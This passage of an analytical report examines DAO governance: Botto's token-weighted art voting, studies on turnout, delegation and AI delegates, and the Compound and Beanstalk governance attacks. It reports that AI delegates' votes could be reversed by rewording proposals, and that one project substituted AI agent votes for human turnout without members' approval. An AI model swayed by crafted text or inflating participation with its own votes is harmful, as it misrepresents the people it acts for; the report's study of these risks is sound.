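BIP-95 would have stopped any account from giving more than 100,000 points to one picture in a round. The DAO rejected the cap in May 2026 by 62.2% to 37.8%, or 2.12 million tokens to 1.29 million (MannyBotto, 2026, *BIP-95*). Votes on rules are also weighted by staked tokens, so the holders it would have restricted could vote against it with their full weight. Twenty-two accounts with 100,000 tokens each could have supplied all the votes against, but the tally counts tokens rather than people, so many small holders may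 also have opposed the cap. One sound objection was that a large holder could avoid the cap by splitting tokens among several accounts.

Botto's delegation system lets someone with at least 10,000 staked tokens put voting points into a pool for invited members to vote with. In most DAOs, by contrast, small holders lend their votes to a well-known delegate. Botto's system could spread decisions among more people, but the holder sets the conditions for joining and can remove members, so they could invite only people who share their taste.

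MannyBotto also argues that many large holders have chosen not to use their full voting power because doing so would undermine Botto's independence. But MannyBotto admits in the same proposal that vote dumping still happens. If a single holder can decide the result, restraint by most large holders doesn't protect small ones.

### Paying people to vote

Voters with at least 100 tokens staked share 40% of each round's revenue in proportion to the points they spent, so people who use only the free points get nothing. In 2025 these payments totaled 138.3 ETH (the currency of the Ethereum blockchain), or about $395,000 at the average exchange rate implied by Botto's total revenue for the year.

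A voter's pay doesn't depend on which picture they choose. This avoids the problem in Legion, where a bonus for agreement led workers to copy the crowd. Botto members once discussed paying only people who had voted for the winner, which would have encouraged everyone to guess the favourite. One weakness of the current rule is that someone who puts all their points on the first picture they see earns as much as someone who looks at hundreds.

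Payment also gives people a reason to vote for what will sell. In Fortune's *An ‘inverse cyborg’ named Botto is using AI and blockchain technology* (2025), Klingemann describes a conflict between voters following their own taste and choosing what they think will sell. At first, this incentive was deliberate. Botto used its sale proceeds to buy its own tokens, then destroyed those tokens to raise the value of the rest, which rewarded holders for choosing pictures that would sell at high prices.

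Under the present rule, most voters have little financial incentive to think about a picture's price. If a picture sells for an extra 1 ETH, someone who spent 1% of the points earns another 0.004 ETH, or about $11 at the 2025 rate. Someone who spent 20% earns about $229, and may also own tokens that rise in value. The voters with the most influence over which picture wins therefore also have the most reason to think about its price.

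This makes the training data hard to interpret. The taste model never receives the sale price, but it learns from people who may be trying to predict that price. If half the voters choose what they like and half choose what they expect collectors to buy, the model learns a mixture of the two. Each voter could instead say both which pieces they like and which they expect collectors to buy, and the taste model could be trained only on the pieces they like.

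The money available for voters may also have fallen. Botto's first 42 sales brought in more than 770 ETH, an average of about 18 ETH each. In 2026 the DAO set a minimum auction price of 1 ETH, according to MannyBotto's *BIP-93*. A picture sold at that price leaves 0.4 ETH for all the voters to share.

### Who controls the artist?

INCA, a group that researches DAOs, argued in 2025 that Botto's voters do not really govern it. In its view, most participants label training data in what feels like a game, while insiders and wealthy holders make the important decisions. INCA also objects that the software runs on servers outside the blockchain, so whoever operates them could override a vote.

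Good evidence supports parts of this criticism. Klingemann is the only person who works on the AI code, and he adjusts how the system applies votes, which gives him influence over the aggregation rule itself. Since July 2024 he has also been able to add image models without a vote. In June 2026, *BIP-103* (MannyBotto, 2026) asked the DAO to approve passes that gave their owners voting points, because Botto had issued some of them without the DAO's permission.

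Botto's defence is that Klingemann's job is to prevent human interference, including his own. Nobody may edit the pictures or write prompts to get particular results. Klingemann can add a model without a vote only at the start of a 13-week period, and only if it is open-source and not specialised in one artist's style. Larger changes require the DAO's approval. Voters currently have to trust his account of what the software does, though DAO members are discussing ways to let outsiders check that it follows the rules.

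INCA's criticism also treats insiders and wealthy holders as one group, but their interests can differ. If MannyBotto, which filed these proposals, represents the core team, then token holders defeated the team in the vote on the cap.

In the same week, the DAO unanimously approved a test in which Botto selects its own weekly winner from the 20 pictures with the most points and explains its choice. During the test, the voters' winner still went to auction, as *BIP-96* (MannyBotto, 2026) specified. If the DAO later makes Botto's choice binding, one large holder will find it harder to decide the result alone, but the taste model and the person who maintains it will matter more.

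### Voting on how an AI model should behave

Botto's voters choose pictures, so a poor choice does little harm. In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) applied DAO-style voting to the more sensitive question of how an AI model should describe political videos. They built a platform called Inclusive.AI and recruited 114 people in the United States. Participants read GPT-4's description of a six-minute clip from a 2020 presidential debate, discussed it with an AI system and then with one another, and had 48 hours to vote on how to improve the model.

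The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups of 27 to 30 people. Two groups used weighted voting, in which each token counts as one vote. The other two used quadratic voting, in which the number of votes is the square root of the number of tokens, so four tokens give two votes. Within each pair, everyone in one group had the same number of tokens, while in the other, 20% of the people had 80% of the tokens.

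Quadratic voting can greatly reduce the power of a rich minority. Suppose 20 people have 400 tokens each and 80 people have 25 each. If the two groups put all their tokens on different options, weighted voting gives the 20 people 80% of the votes. With quadratic voting, each rich person has 20 votes and each of the others has five, so both groups have 400 votes. This works only if people can't open extra accounts. A rich person who split 400 tokens equally among 16 accounts would have 80 votes instead of 20. Botto's training rule has a similar weakness, since one person with several accounts can be counted as several voters.

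The table shows the average share of tokens that participants gave to each option.

| Option | Quadratic, equal | Quadratic, 20/80 | Weighted, equal | Weighted, 20/80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the current model | 8% | 12% | 12% | 14% |
| Give more specific facts | 43% | 33% | 39% | 40% |
| Add a user feedback loop | 15% | 22% | 19% | 19% |
| Analyse speakers' emotions | 26% | 31% | 29% | 24% |

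All four groups ranked the options in the same order. Sharma and colleagues report that unequal power narrowed the gap between the feedback loop and the analysis of emotions, and they warn that a few influential people could distort decisions about AI models. The warning is reasonable, but these figures support it only weakly. They count every participant's choices equally, however many tokens that person had, so they can't show how much the rich participants changed the result. The gap also narrowed by only two to five percentage points, which could easily be chance in groups this small.

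The voting rules had clearer effects on how people felt about the process. Both quadratic voting and equal power made participants significantly less worried about unexpected outcomes, and those with equal power rated the process higher for political equality. Overall satisfaction was similar in all four groups, from 3.89 to 4.17 out of five. The group with quadratic voting and unequal power gave the highest rating, so people can be satisfied with a process that gives them unequal influence.

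A later study of the platform, conducted with funding from OpenAI, had 177 participants from around the world, according to Penn State's *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*. In the American experiment, some participants doubted that developers would implement what they had voted for. Botto's voters can see their chosen picture go to auction, but they have no comparable way to check what the taste model learned from their votes.

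## Who votes when decisions are frequent: evidence from DAOs

Botto's voters judge pictures once a week. Members of most other DAOs vote on money and software, in some cases nearly every day.

### From proposal to execution

A proposal is usually for a payment from the DAO's funds or a change to the software it controls. Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *DAO-AI*. An eligible member submits the proposal, members discuss it on a public forum, and token holders vote. The proposal passes if enough voting power takes part (the quorum) and a large enough share of it is in favour. Smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain, then carry out the decision. Some DAOs wait before this last step so that members can object or leave.

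*Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) reports that members of Compound, a lending service, had submitted 393 proposals by June 2025, and that its contracts had executed 317 of them.

If people vote on the blockchain itself, the contracts can execute the result automatically, but voting can be expensive. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (Balietti, Saggese and Strohmaier, 2026) explains that most DAOs now use websites such as Snapshot instead, where voters usually depend on trusted members to carry out the result.

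### Why most voters don't study the proposals

Suppose a good decision would make a DAO worth $1 million more. That decision is worth $100 to a member who owns 0.01% of the tokens. If their vote has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing the result, casting it is worth ten cents on average. *Democracy for DAOs* (Okutan, Schmid and Pignolet, 2025) cites an average cost of $7.88 per vote on Compound. Even where voting is free, reading a technical proposal takes more than ten cents' worth of time. Economists call the decision not to read it "rational ignorance".

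A member with 5% of the tokens would gain $50,000 from the same decision and is far more likely to change the result. Large holders therefore have more reason to study proposals, as well as more votes.

People who haven't studied a proposal can still vote by following someone else. Snapshot normally shows who wrote a proposal, how each person voted and the running total. Balietti and colleagues examined 127,281 Snapshot proposals from 2020 to 2023 and found that the option the proposal's author chose received 58.8 percentage points more of the voting power than an otherwise similar option. The option listed first received 7.7 points more.

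Part of the proposal author's advantage comes from the author's own tokens. Among proposals where both the author and other people voted, removing the author's votes cut the advantage from 45.6 points to 29.7. The rest could come from voters copying the author, or from authors proposing only what they already expect to pass. The researchers don't claim to have shown a cause. The advantage was smaller in the largest financial DAOs, at 27 to 33 points, which is consistent with people copying less when more is at stake.

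### Turnout as a share of what?

*Slaying the Dragon* (Balietti, Saggese and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found average participation of about 6.3% in DAOs, compared with 70% to 80% in traditional companies. It also reports that less than 10% of tokens are used in votes at Compound and at Uniswap, a token exchange run by a DAO. Okutan and colleagues, however, report higher figures of 34% for Compound and 31.4% for Uniswap.

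Most of this gap probably exists because some researchers measured turnout as a share of registered tokens and others as a share of all tokens issued. Many DAOs let people vote only with tokens they have registered. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* that holders had registered about 19% of all the tokens issued by each of these two DAOs. A turnout of about a third of registered tokens is therefore only 6% or 7% of all tokens. This check is rough because the figures come from different years, but it suggests that both sets of turnout figures could be right.

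Pahari and colleagues studied 48 DAOs with large funds, 36 of which require holders to register their tokens. On average, holders had registered 21% of eligible tokens. (Tokens in a DAO's own treasury, or promised to staff who haven't yet earned them, shouldn't normally be used to vote, so they don't count as eligible.) Only four of the 36 DAOs had more than half of their eligible tokens registered. Goldfinch, a lending service that checks voters' identities, had less than 1% registered.

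Many of the missing tokens were on exchanges or in lending services, where people keep them to trade or earn interest. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, these services held more tokens than holders had registered to vote. In 2022 the exchange Binance registered its customers' Uniswap tokens, but after a public outcry it withdrew the registration and called it a mistake. Pahari and colleagues suggest that exchanges should pass the votes on to their customers in proportion to the tokens each customer owns. That would let more people vote, though people who leave tokens on an exchange may not want to.

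Fifteen of the DAOs require voters to lock up, or stake, their tokens. Locking makes it risky to buy votes for a hostile proposal, because the buyer can't sell the tokens immediately if their price falls. But it also deters ordinary members from voting. At Curve, another token exchange, full voting power requires a four-year lock.

Members can avoid the wait by giving their tokens to an intermediary. The intermediary locks the tokens and keeps the votes, but it pays the members most of the income and gives them substitute tokens that they can sell at any time. One intermediary now holds 53% of the voting power at Curve, another holds 57% at Angle, and a third holds 65% at Balancer. The locking rule was meant to protect these DAOs from a sudden takeover, but it has led to each having a single voter that can outvote everyone else.

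### When proposals increase faster than voters

*Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (Tchuente, 2026) tests whether participation keeps up as proposals become more frequent. The data cover 136 DAOs over ten quarters, from the second quarter of 2020 to the third quarter of 2022. Each of the 686 observations is one DAO in one quarter, and the median was seven proposals per quarter.

Tchuente's model relates the number of proposals, *P*, to the number of active voters, *V*, meaning people who voted at least once in the quarter:

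ln *V* = *α* + *γ* + *β*₁*x* + *β*₂ max(*x* − *c*, 0) + error, where *x* = ln(1 + *P*)

Each DAO has its own *α* to account for lasting differences such as size, and each quarter has its own *γ* to account for events that affect every DAO, such as a market crash. The model therefore compares a DAO's busy quarters with its own quiet ones. The *β*₂ term puts a kink in the line at *c*, where the slope changes from *β*₁ below to *β*₁ + *β*₂ above. Tchuente tried many values of *c* and kept the one that fitted the data best.

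In the best fit, the break was at about 9.4 proposals a quarter. Below it the slope was 1.104, so doubling the number of proposals was associated with slightly more than twice as many active voters. Above it the slope was 0.601, so doubling the proposals was associated with only about 50% more voters. The change in slope was statistically significant (*p* = 0.012).

The exact position of the break is uncertain. When Tchuente repeated the estimate on resampled sets of DAOs, 95% of the breaks fell between about two and 34 proposals. Tchuente also warns that the result does not prove that extra proposals lower participation. A quarter with many proposals may also have a dispute or a campaign to mobilise voters, and either could affect who votes.

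The slower growth could also occur without voter fatigue. Suppose a DAO has 1,000 members, and each has a 10% chance of voting on any proposal. About 410 different people would vote in a quarter with five proposals, 651 in a quarter with ten, and 878 in a quarter with 20. The number of active voters rises by 59% with the first doubling and by 35% with the second, although turnout on each proposal stays at 10%. Growth slows because more of the people voting on later proposals have already voted that quarter. Turnout on each proposal would be a better test of fatigue.

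Tchuente also measured the three largest voters' share of the voting power cast in a quarter. The median was 0.889, so in half of the observations three voters cast at least 88.9% of the votes. This figure needs some caution because it conflicts with the paper's other measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all voters' shares and equals 1 if one person casts every vote. If three voters cast 88.9% of the votes, the index must be at least 0.263, so its median should also be at least 0.263, but Tchuente reports 0.236. The two measures can't come from exactly the same vote shares, although both indicate that a few voters dominate.

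Concentration fell as proposals became more frequent, up to about 17 a quarter, and then rose slightly. Beyond that point, doubling the number of proposals was associated with an increase of about 0.02 in the index. The change of direction was not statistically significant for the top-three share.

An AI agent could need decisions far more often than any of these DAOs. The Board's two rounds a day come to about 180 a quarter. One decision a minute would come to about 131,000 a quarter, roughly 14,000 times as many as at Tchuente's break. No data come close to that number, so any estimate is an extrapolation. If the upper slope still held, the agent would attract about 290 times as many voters as at the break, with nearly 50 times as many decisions per voter. Someone who spent 30 seconds on every decision would vote for 12 hours a day.

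### High turnout on the Internet Computer

Some DAOs hold frequent votes without losing participation. Okutan and colleagues studied 14 DAOs on the Internet Computer, a blockchain that hosts applications, using more than 3,000 proposals submitted up to September 2024. On average, 64% of the voting power took part in a vote. In the four Ethereum DAOs they used for comparison, participation was between 29% and 39%.

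OpenChat, a messaging service, averaged 48 proposals a month, or about 145 a quarter. That is 15 times Tchuente's break, yet the share of voting power taking part rose from 52% in January 2024 to 71% in September. Frequent proposals therefore don't necessarily reduce participation.

Voting on the Internet Computer is free, and most of the DAOs pay people for it. Members can also set their accounts to follow other voters. They choose whom to follow for each type of proposal, and the account votes automatically when a majority of those it follows agree. An account set up this way counts as taking part even if its owner never opens a proposal.

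This automatic voting may explain much of the difference. Participation was typically lower on critical proposals, such as those that spend a DAO's funds. Okutan and colleagues think this is mostly because following takes more effort to set up for these proposals. If so, the turnout figures partly measure how easy it is to automate a vote.

The 64% is also a share of the voting power in locked tokens, so it leaves out people who hold tokens but never locked them. One of the researchers who made the comparison with other blockchains works at DFINITY, the foundation behind the Internet Computer, and so has an interest in the result. The researchers leave how power is distributed among the accounts to later research, so it isn't clear how many people the automatic votes follow.

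### Delegation and its cost

Following another voter is a form of delegation, which is the main remedy for low turnout in DAOs. On Ethereum, a holder usually assigns all their votes to one delegate and can take them back at any time. One delegate can then study a proposal on behalf of thousands of holders, and has more reason to do so than a small holder, because a delegate with 5% of the votes may well decide the result. But delegates don't need to own many tokens, so they may have little to lose from a bad decision.

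Pahari and colleagues conclude that delegation increases participation but often concentrates power. They compared the ten largest delegates with the ten largest direct voters. In 20% of the DAOs, the delegates' combined share of voting power was more than five percentage points higher. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, it was 19.5 points higher. But the difference was negligible in about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation.

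In 39 of the 48 DAOs, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power, so most of the concentration probably comes from who owns the tokens rather than from delegation. The rules for delegating also matter. At 0x, a trading service where holders can divide their votes among several delegates, delegation made power less concentrated.

Messias and Ide counted how many delegates it would take to control half of the delegated votes. They also counted the accounts that had delegated to themselves, which is how people at these DAOs keep their own vote.

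| DAO | Delegations to oneself | Delegates with half the delegated votes |
|---|---|---|
| ENS (internet names) | 29% | 1 |
| Compound | 83% | 13 |
| Uniswap | 92% | 16 |

At Compound and Uniswap, most accounts in the delegation system keep their own vote, but a few delegates hold half of the voting power. The single delegate at ENS may not be a person, because Pahari and colleagues found that ENS has allowed votes to be registered for tokens from its own treasury, and one account may hold all of those votes.

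Messias and Ide blame part of the concentration on Tally, a website where many holders chose their delegates. By default, it listed the delegates with the most votes first, which helped them attract more. To learn whether delegates share the interests of the people they represent, the researchers matched forum members to blockchain accounts, used a language model to extract topics from 15,259 posts, and grouped 391 accounts by interest. Some members cared mainly about finances, for example, and others about technical upgrades.

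They conclude that delegates' interests often differ from those of token holders, but they give no figure for how often, and their method is poorly suited to finding one. They identified accounts through Tally's delegate profiles, so the 391 accounts mostly belong to delegates or people who could become delegates. Small holders who delegate and never post on a forum don't appear. To measure the problem, researchers could ask a sample of delegators how they would have voted on recent proposals and compare the answers with their delegates' votes.

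Two of the DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, Illuvium and ParagonsDAO, elect a council instead. Each council has seven members, who serve six-month terms and have one vote apiece. This prevents one popular delegate from collecting most of the power, but voters can't withdraw their support until the next election.

### AI delegates

A human delegate could keep up with OpenChat's proposals but not with an agent that needs a decision every minute. Software could keep up with such an agent, and if every member had their own AI delegate, votes would not have to be concentrated among a few people.

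*Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout* (Shah, Abels and colleagues, 2025) simulates this arrangement over a long series of votes. When some voters were absent, influence became less equal and people went longer without a decision they supported. The researchers then gave each absent voter a delegate that had learned that person's preferences and voted only on their behalf. This typically restored fairness to a level not significantly different from full turnout. In a real DAO, the people who most need a delegate would be the hardest to represent, because people who rarely vote leave little data for software to learn from.

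Capponi and colleagues tested an AI voter on 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs. They told it to choose whatever would best help the organisation grow, so it wasn't acting as a personal delegate. It picked the winning option 92.5% of the time, while regular human voters did so 76.6% of the time on average. But most of these votes were easy to predict, because the winning option received 94% of the voting power on average. On the 156 proposals where the winning option had 60% or less, the AI picked it only 54.2% of the time. Matching the result is also the wrong test for a personal delegate, which should vote against the majority whenever its owner would.

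In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes building an AI delegate to vote on his behalf. He gave it his views on how companies should be run and tested it on a contentious shareholder proposal at Microsoft. It voted as he would have, for the reasons he would have given. He then built a second version to imitate ISS, a firm that advises shareholders on how to vote, and it agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 proposals. But changing a proposal's text could reverse either version's vote. Hall concluded that AI should advise voters but not vote for them unsupervised. If thousands of members relied on the same model, one carefully worded proposal could mislead them all.

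A few AI delegates have cast real votes. In 2025 the Polkadot blockchain's delegate programme accepted Cybergov, a system that uses language models to vote on referendums. Karim called the project a "social experiment" in the application to run it, *Decentralized Voices Cohort 5*. All three of Cybergov's AI agents abstained in one vote recorded by Polkassembly, a site for discussing Polkadot's referendums. No figures show whether Cybergov improved any decisions.

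The clearest results come from Event Horizon, a project that received delegated votes from the DAO of Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum. *Lessons Learned from the First Wave of Experiments with AI in Governance* reports that the project's grant was meant to bring in more human voters. The target was 2,625 participants, but only about 10 to 15 people voted on each proposal. The team then switched to AI agents, which cast 80 to 90 votes per proposal. Members objected that they had not approved the change, and the DAO let the delegation expire around September 2025.

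The dispute was about permission, so it is little evidence of whether the AI agents voted well. It does show a problem with using turnout as a target, because the number of votes rose at least fivefold without any sign that more people were taking part. A DAO that allows AI delegates would need to count their votes separately from those that people cast themselves.

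## How small groups take control: Compound and Beanstalk

When few people vote, a small group can win by turning up together. If 5% of the voting power takes part in a majority vote, a bloc with just over 2.5% of the total decides the result. That 5% includes the bloc's own votes. A bloc that provokes opposition needs more. Suppose it holds a share *g* of all voting power, and a fraction *r* of the rest turns out to vote against it. The bloc wins if

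*g* > *r*(1 − *g*), or equivalently *g* > *r* / (1 + *r*)

The bloc needs just over 4.8% of the total to win if 5% of the rest vote against it, and just over a third if half of the rest do.

The effect of a quorum depends on which votes count towards it. Suppose a DAO requires 10% of the voting power to take part, a bloc has 6%, and its opponents have 5%. If the opponents vote, turnout reaches 11% and the bloc wins by six to five. If they don't vote, the bloc's proposal fails for lack of a quorum. Opponents therefore have to guess whether voting will help or hurt them. A quorum that counts only votes in favour avoids this problem, because the bloc and its allies must reach it on their own.

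Repeated rounds help a patient bloc. If one round in 20, at random, has turnout low enough for the bloc to win, it has a 64% chance of meeting at least one such round in 20 tries and a 95% chance in 60. The Board holds two rounds a day, or 60 in a month. A bloc that wants money has to win only once, because voters can't reverse a payment.

### Three votes on Compound's treasury

In 2024 a group called the Golden Boys, led by a pseudonymous investor known as Humpy, tried three times to get tokens from the treasury of Compound, the lending service. Compound's published rules let anyone with 25,000 of its tokens, called COMP, make a proposal. After about two days the software records how many votes each account has, and a three-day vote begins. To pass, a proposal needs a majority and at least 400,000 votes in favour, or about 4% of all COMP. The contracts can carry it out two days later.

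Humpy (2024), in *Treasury to Invest 5% of COMP holdings into goldCOMP Vault*, asked for 92,000 COMP in May. The tokens would go to the Golden Boys' "multisig", an account that acts only when several of its holders sign. The group would invest them for a year in a vault it had created and then return them. Humpy said the vault would help to earn about 10% a year.

Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin, the security firm that advises Compound, raised the alarm the next day. According to Haig's *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack*, five accounts had just delegated more than 228,000 votes to the proposal's author, bringing the author's total to 325,333, or 81% of the quorum. Opponents rallied, and Humpy cancelled the proposal. The group tried again in July with a revised contract, lost, and filed a third version, Proposal 289, on 24 July.

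| Proposal | COMP requested | Votes for | Votes against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 247 (May) | 92,000 | about 97,000 | about 710,000 | cancelled |
| 279 (15 July) | 92,000 | 118,530 | 578,660 | failed |
| 289 (24 July) | 499,000 | 682,191 | 633,636 | passed, then cancelled |

The figures for the second vote come from Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024), and those for the third from The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). Haig gives the first vote as a percentage, so the totals for that vote are approximate.

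In both early votes, the group's proposal got far fewer votes than the 325,333 that Lewellen had found. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War*, by alextnetto.eth, guiriba.eth and colleagues, says the second vote may have been a test of how many votes the opponents could gather. The vote counts are consistent with this, but they would also be consistent with some of the accounts joining the group later.

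Proposal 289 would have failed in July if its opponents had cast as many votes as they did in May. They cast about 76,000 fewer and lost by 48,555. Lewellen had warned that the third vote would run over a weekend, when many members were likely to be away. Opponents may also have tired of voting on the same idea, or some of their tokens may have changed hands. Overall turnout was high for Compound, at about 13% of all COMP, but the votes came from only 57 addresses, according to Rekt's *The Humpy Dance*. Many of the largest holders were exchanges and investment funds that did not take part, so the opponents had few additional votes to draw on.

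The proposal's description also understated its size. The group had raised its request from 92,000 to 499,000 COMP, but still described it as 5% of the treasury's idle COMP. If 92,000 was 5%, then 499,000 was about 27%, which is close to the "1/4th" in Bankless' *Compound Negotiates Crisis*. The 499,000 tokens were worth about $24 million.

### Theft, investment or takeover?

Humpy rejected the accusation of theft, saying that the money would go into a contract that allowed only a short list of actions, and that the group would need the DAO's permission to invest or withdraw it. Wintermute, a trading firm that votes in the DAO, replied that only the Golden Boys could carry out a withdrawal. Both descriptions were accurate, because the DAO could permit the group to return the money but could not force it to.

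Other members thought it was a poor investment. Bryan Colligan, who led Compound's growth team, told members that most of the alternatives his team was considering offered returns starting at 15% to 20% a year. The Block also quotes Ogle, one of the multisig's five named members, who had not known about the vote. Ogle considered the group self-serving but did not think it meant harm.

The votes attached to the tokens were a more serious problem than the yield, because the group could choose who voted with the COMP in its vault. Another 499,000 votes would have raised its total from 682,191 to about 1.18 million, almost twice as many as its opponents had just cast. One victory would have made the next ones easier, as in OpenChaos, where voters changed the voting rules.

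An hour after the vote ended, a member filed a counter-proposal to put a community multisig in charge of the contract that carries out Compound's decisions. According to block counts from alextnetto.eth and colleagues, Compound records voting power about 44 hours after someone files a proposal, and its contracts wait 48 hours before carrying out a decision. The counter-vote would therefore have used balances from about three hours before the Golden Boys could receive the new tokens. If the member had filed it five hours later, the group might have voted on it with tokens from the treasury. But the counter-proposal could not have passed in time to stop the transfer itself.

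The two sides settled before the transfer happened. The Golden Boys cancelled Proposal 289, and the DAO dropped its counter-proposal and agreed to consider sharing revenue with people who stake COMP. Inverse Finance's *Proposal to Unpause COMP Market on FiRM* puts the amount at 30% of existing reserves and 30% of those added each year. Balietti and colleagues write in *Slaying the Dragon* that the disputed vote sent 30% of reserves to Humpy's vault, but that percentage comes from the settlement. Blockworks, a financial news site, reports that delegates from Wintermute and OpenZeppelin approved of the truce.

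OpenZeppelin's *Strengthening DeFi* counts this as an attack that the firm prevented. The firm's warnings may well have brought out more opponents, but the group still won the vote and gave up the money only in exchange for something else it wanted. The two-day delay gave the opponents time to negotiate.

### How borrowed votes emptied Beanstalk

The Golden Boys spent months acquiring votes. In April 2022, an attacker used votes that lasted for a single transaction to take control of Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to hold its value at one dollar.

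Halborn's *Explained* describes an emergency rule in Beanstalk that let members carry out a proposal after only 24 hours if two-thirds of the voting power supported it. According to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*, the flaw was that the software measured voting power when someone invoked the rule and did not check how long anyone had held that power.

The attacker filed a proposal that would transfer Beanstalk's funds, waited a day, and took out a flash loan of more than $1 billion. A flash loan must be borrowed and repaid within one blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, so the lender asks for no collateral. In that transaction, the attacker converted the loan into votes, approved the proposal, took the funds and repaid the lender. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, of which the attacker kept $76 million, according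 to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit*.

Beanstalk's 24-hour wait did not help because it came before the votes appeared. Members could read the proposal during that day, but it had too little support to look dangerous. At Compound the wait came after the vote, when everyone knew the result and could still respond.

Compound records voting power before the vote, which would also have defeated this attack because nobody can hold a flash loan for that long. The Paypers' *Beanstalk reports USD 182 mln attack* quotes a summary in which Beanstalk's developers blamed the way they had counted support. After Beanstalk relaunched in August 2022, members voted on Snapshot and a multisig carried out the results, so winning a vote no longer moved money automatically.

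### Insiders and last-minute buyers

A DAO's own staff and developers may have enough votes to control it. In *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) examined 35,124 Snapshot proposals from 872 DAOs and measured the share of votes cast by "contributors", meaning the projects' owners, administrators and developers. Contributors cast more than half of the votes on average in 66 DAOs (7.54%, by their calculation). In nine of those, only contributors voted.

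Contributors in these DAOs could have decided votes alone if they agreed with one another. The researchers counted all contributors' votes, whether or not the contributors agreed, and included contributors to other DAOs. In a typical DAO, contributors cast a much smaller share of the votes, with a median of 4.26%.

For a second measure, the researchers counted only people voting in their own DAO and looked at whether they had backed the winning option. By this measure, these insiders had "decided" 2,100 proposals, or 6% of the total, across 178 DAOs. But the test can include proposals that would have had the same result without the insiders. If insiders cast 36% of the vote for the winner, other people cast 34% for it, and the runner-up gets 30%, the researchers would count the proposal as decided by insiders, although the other 34% would have been enough to win.

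People can also buy voting tokens shortly before a vote. Kitzler and colleagues recalculated the results of 8,116 proposals using the tokens each voter owned on earlier days, while keeping the voters' choices the same. In 14.81% of cases, the leading option changed at least once during the 100 days before the vote. These changes became more common as the vote approached. Some voters may have been buying influence, but people also trade tokens when a proposal makes them more or less attractive. The researchers say they have identified only a pattern.

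Insiders can profit from a proposal even without controlling the vote. Balietti and colleagues cite a study of 342 DAOs by Cong and colleagues, which found that the people managing proposals earned 9.5% more than the market by trading on inside information. Other voters made no significant short-term gains. Someone with advance knowledge can buy tokens before a popular proposal becomes public. A trader can also bet that a token's price will fall, then vote for something harmful and profit from the drop. Token voting gives people a reason to vote well only if they lose money when the organisation suffers.

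### What the defences cost a fast agent

Fixing voting power at an earlier date is the easiest defence. The software can use last week's balances to count a vote held now, so the agent loses no time. This stops anyone from gaining votes through flash loans or last-minute purchases, but it also excludes people who joined during the week and lets people who sold their tokens still vote. It wouldn't have stopped the Golden Boys, who had gathered many of their votes by May. Long token locks, like those at Curve, may do more to deter such a bloc. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a theoretical and empirical study in the journal Management Science, offers some support for this, finding that concentrated ownership slows a platform's growth, but less so where members have long-term incentives.

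A delay before execution is far more disruptive. Compound needs at least a week to make any change. A two-day wait alone would put The Board four rounds behind, so the agent would be building a request that voters had chosen for an older version of the site. With the same wait, an agent that needs a decision every minute would have 2,880 decisions waiting. It could delay only rare actions that are hard to undo, such as large payments, and would need some way to recognise them.

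In an emergency, Compound lets a small group stop things quickly but not start them. Its "pause guardian" can switch off borrowing, for example, but can't switch it back on or prevent customers from withdrawing their money. OpenZeppelin's *Compound Case Study* notes that changes to limits still have to go through the seven-day process. This division would suit a coding agent, which can usually stop without doing harm, but it would be less suitable for a robot that might be crossing a road when someone pressed stop.

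If Compound had required 700,000 votes in favour, Proposal 289 would have failed by 17,809 votes, but the missing tokens would have cost the Golden Boys less than $900,000 at about $48 each. A quorum of a million would have been much harder to reach, but alextnetto.eth and colleagues report that no vote had reached that level since December 2022, so ordinary proposals would have failed too. An agent that can't wait also needs a default action for rounds that miss the quorum. If the default is to continue with the present plan, anyone who likes that plan can protect it by persuading others not to vote.

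Large holders can also hide their strength until the last minute. OpenZeppelin offers DAOs a module that keeps voting open for a minimum time after a proposal reaches its quorum, so that opponents can respond. The drawback is that nobody knows in advance when a close vote will end.

A veto council can act faster than the full membership. ENS, which manages internet names on Ethereum, created one in 2024 after research suggested that an attacker could make up to three times what they spent. As a stopgap, ENS had delegated 3.8 million votes to a contract that could only vote against proposals. That contract is probably the single delegate that held half of all the delegated votes. The council can cancel a decision during the delay but can't make one, so someone who bribed or hacked its members could only block decisions. After two years, anyone can remove the council's power.

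After the dispute, Compound gave its community multisig a similar power to cancel proposals that are malicious or technically unsound. The power also expires, and members let it lapse in February and September 2025 before renewing it, according to the renewal proposals on Tally. Since a proposal takes at least a week, the DAO went without this protection for at least several days each time. Compound Foundation's *Extend Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2026) extended the power to February 2030, which reduces the risk of another gap but leaves the same small group with a veto for four years.

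A council can protect an agent only if its members see each decision before the agent acts. If the agent acts every minute, members would have to watch constantly, and they would probably tire, as people do when they approve an AI agent's every command. Software could select the decisions members should see, but whoever wrote its rules would decide what the council could veto.

### When is winning by turning up unfair?

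Nobody can tell capture from ordinary politics just by counting votes. The Golden Boys won with about 7% of all COMP, but their opponents had only about 6%. If every win with a small share of all tokens were illegitimate, almost every DAO decision would be, including most that nobody disputes. People who organise, persuade others and vote regularly will have more influence than people who don't, and a rule against this would punish participation.

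Few people would call the Beanstalk takeover politics, even though the software carried out the attacker's proposal exactly as its developers had programmed it to. The attacker's voting power existed only because of a loan, nobody else could respond between the vote and the transfer, and the attacker had nothing to lose when Beanstalk collapsed.

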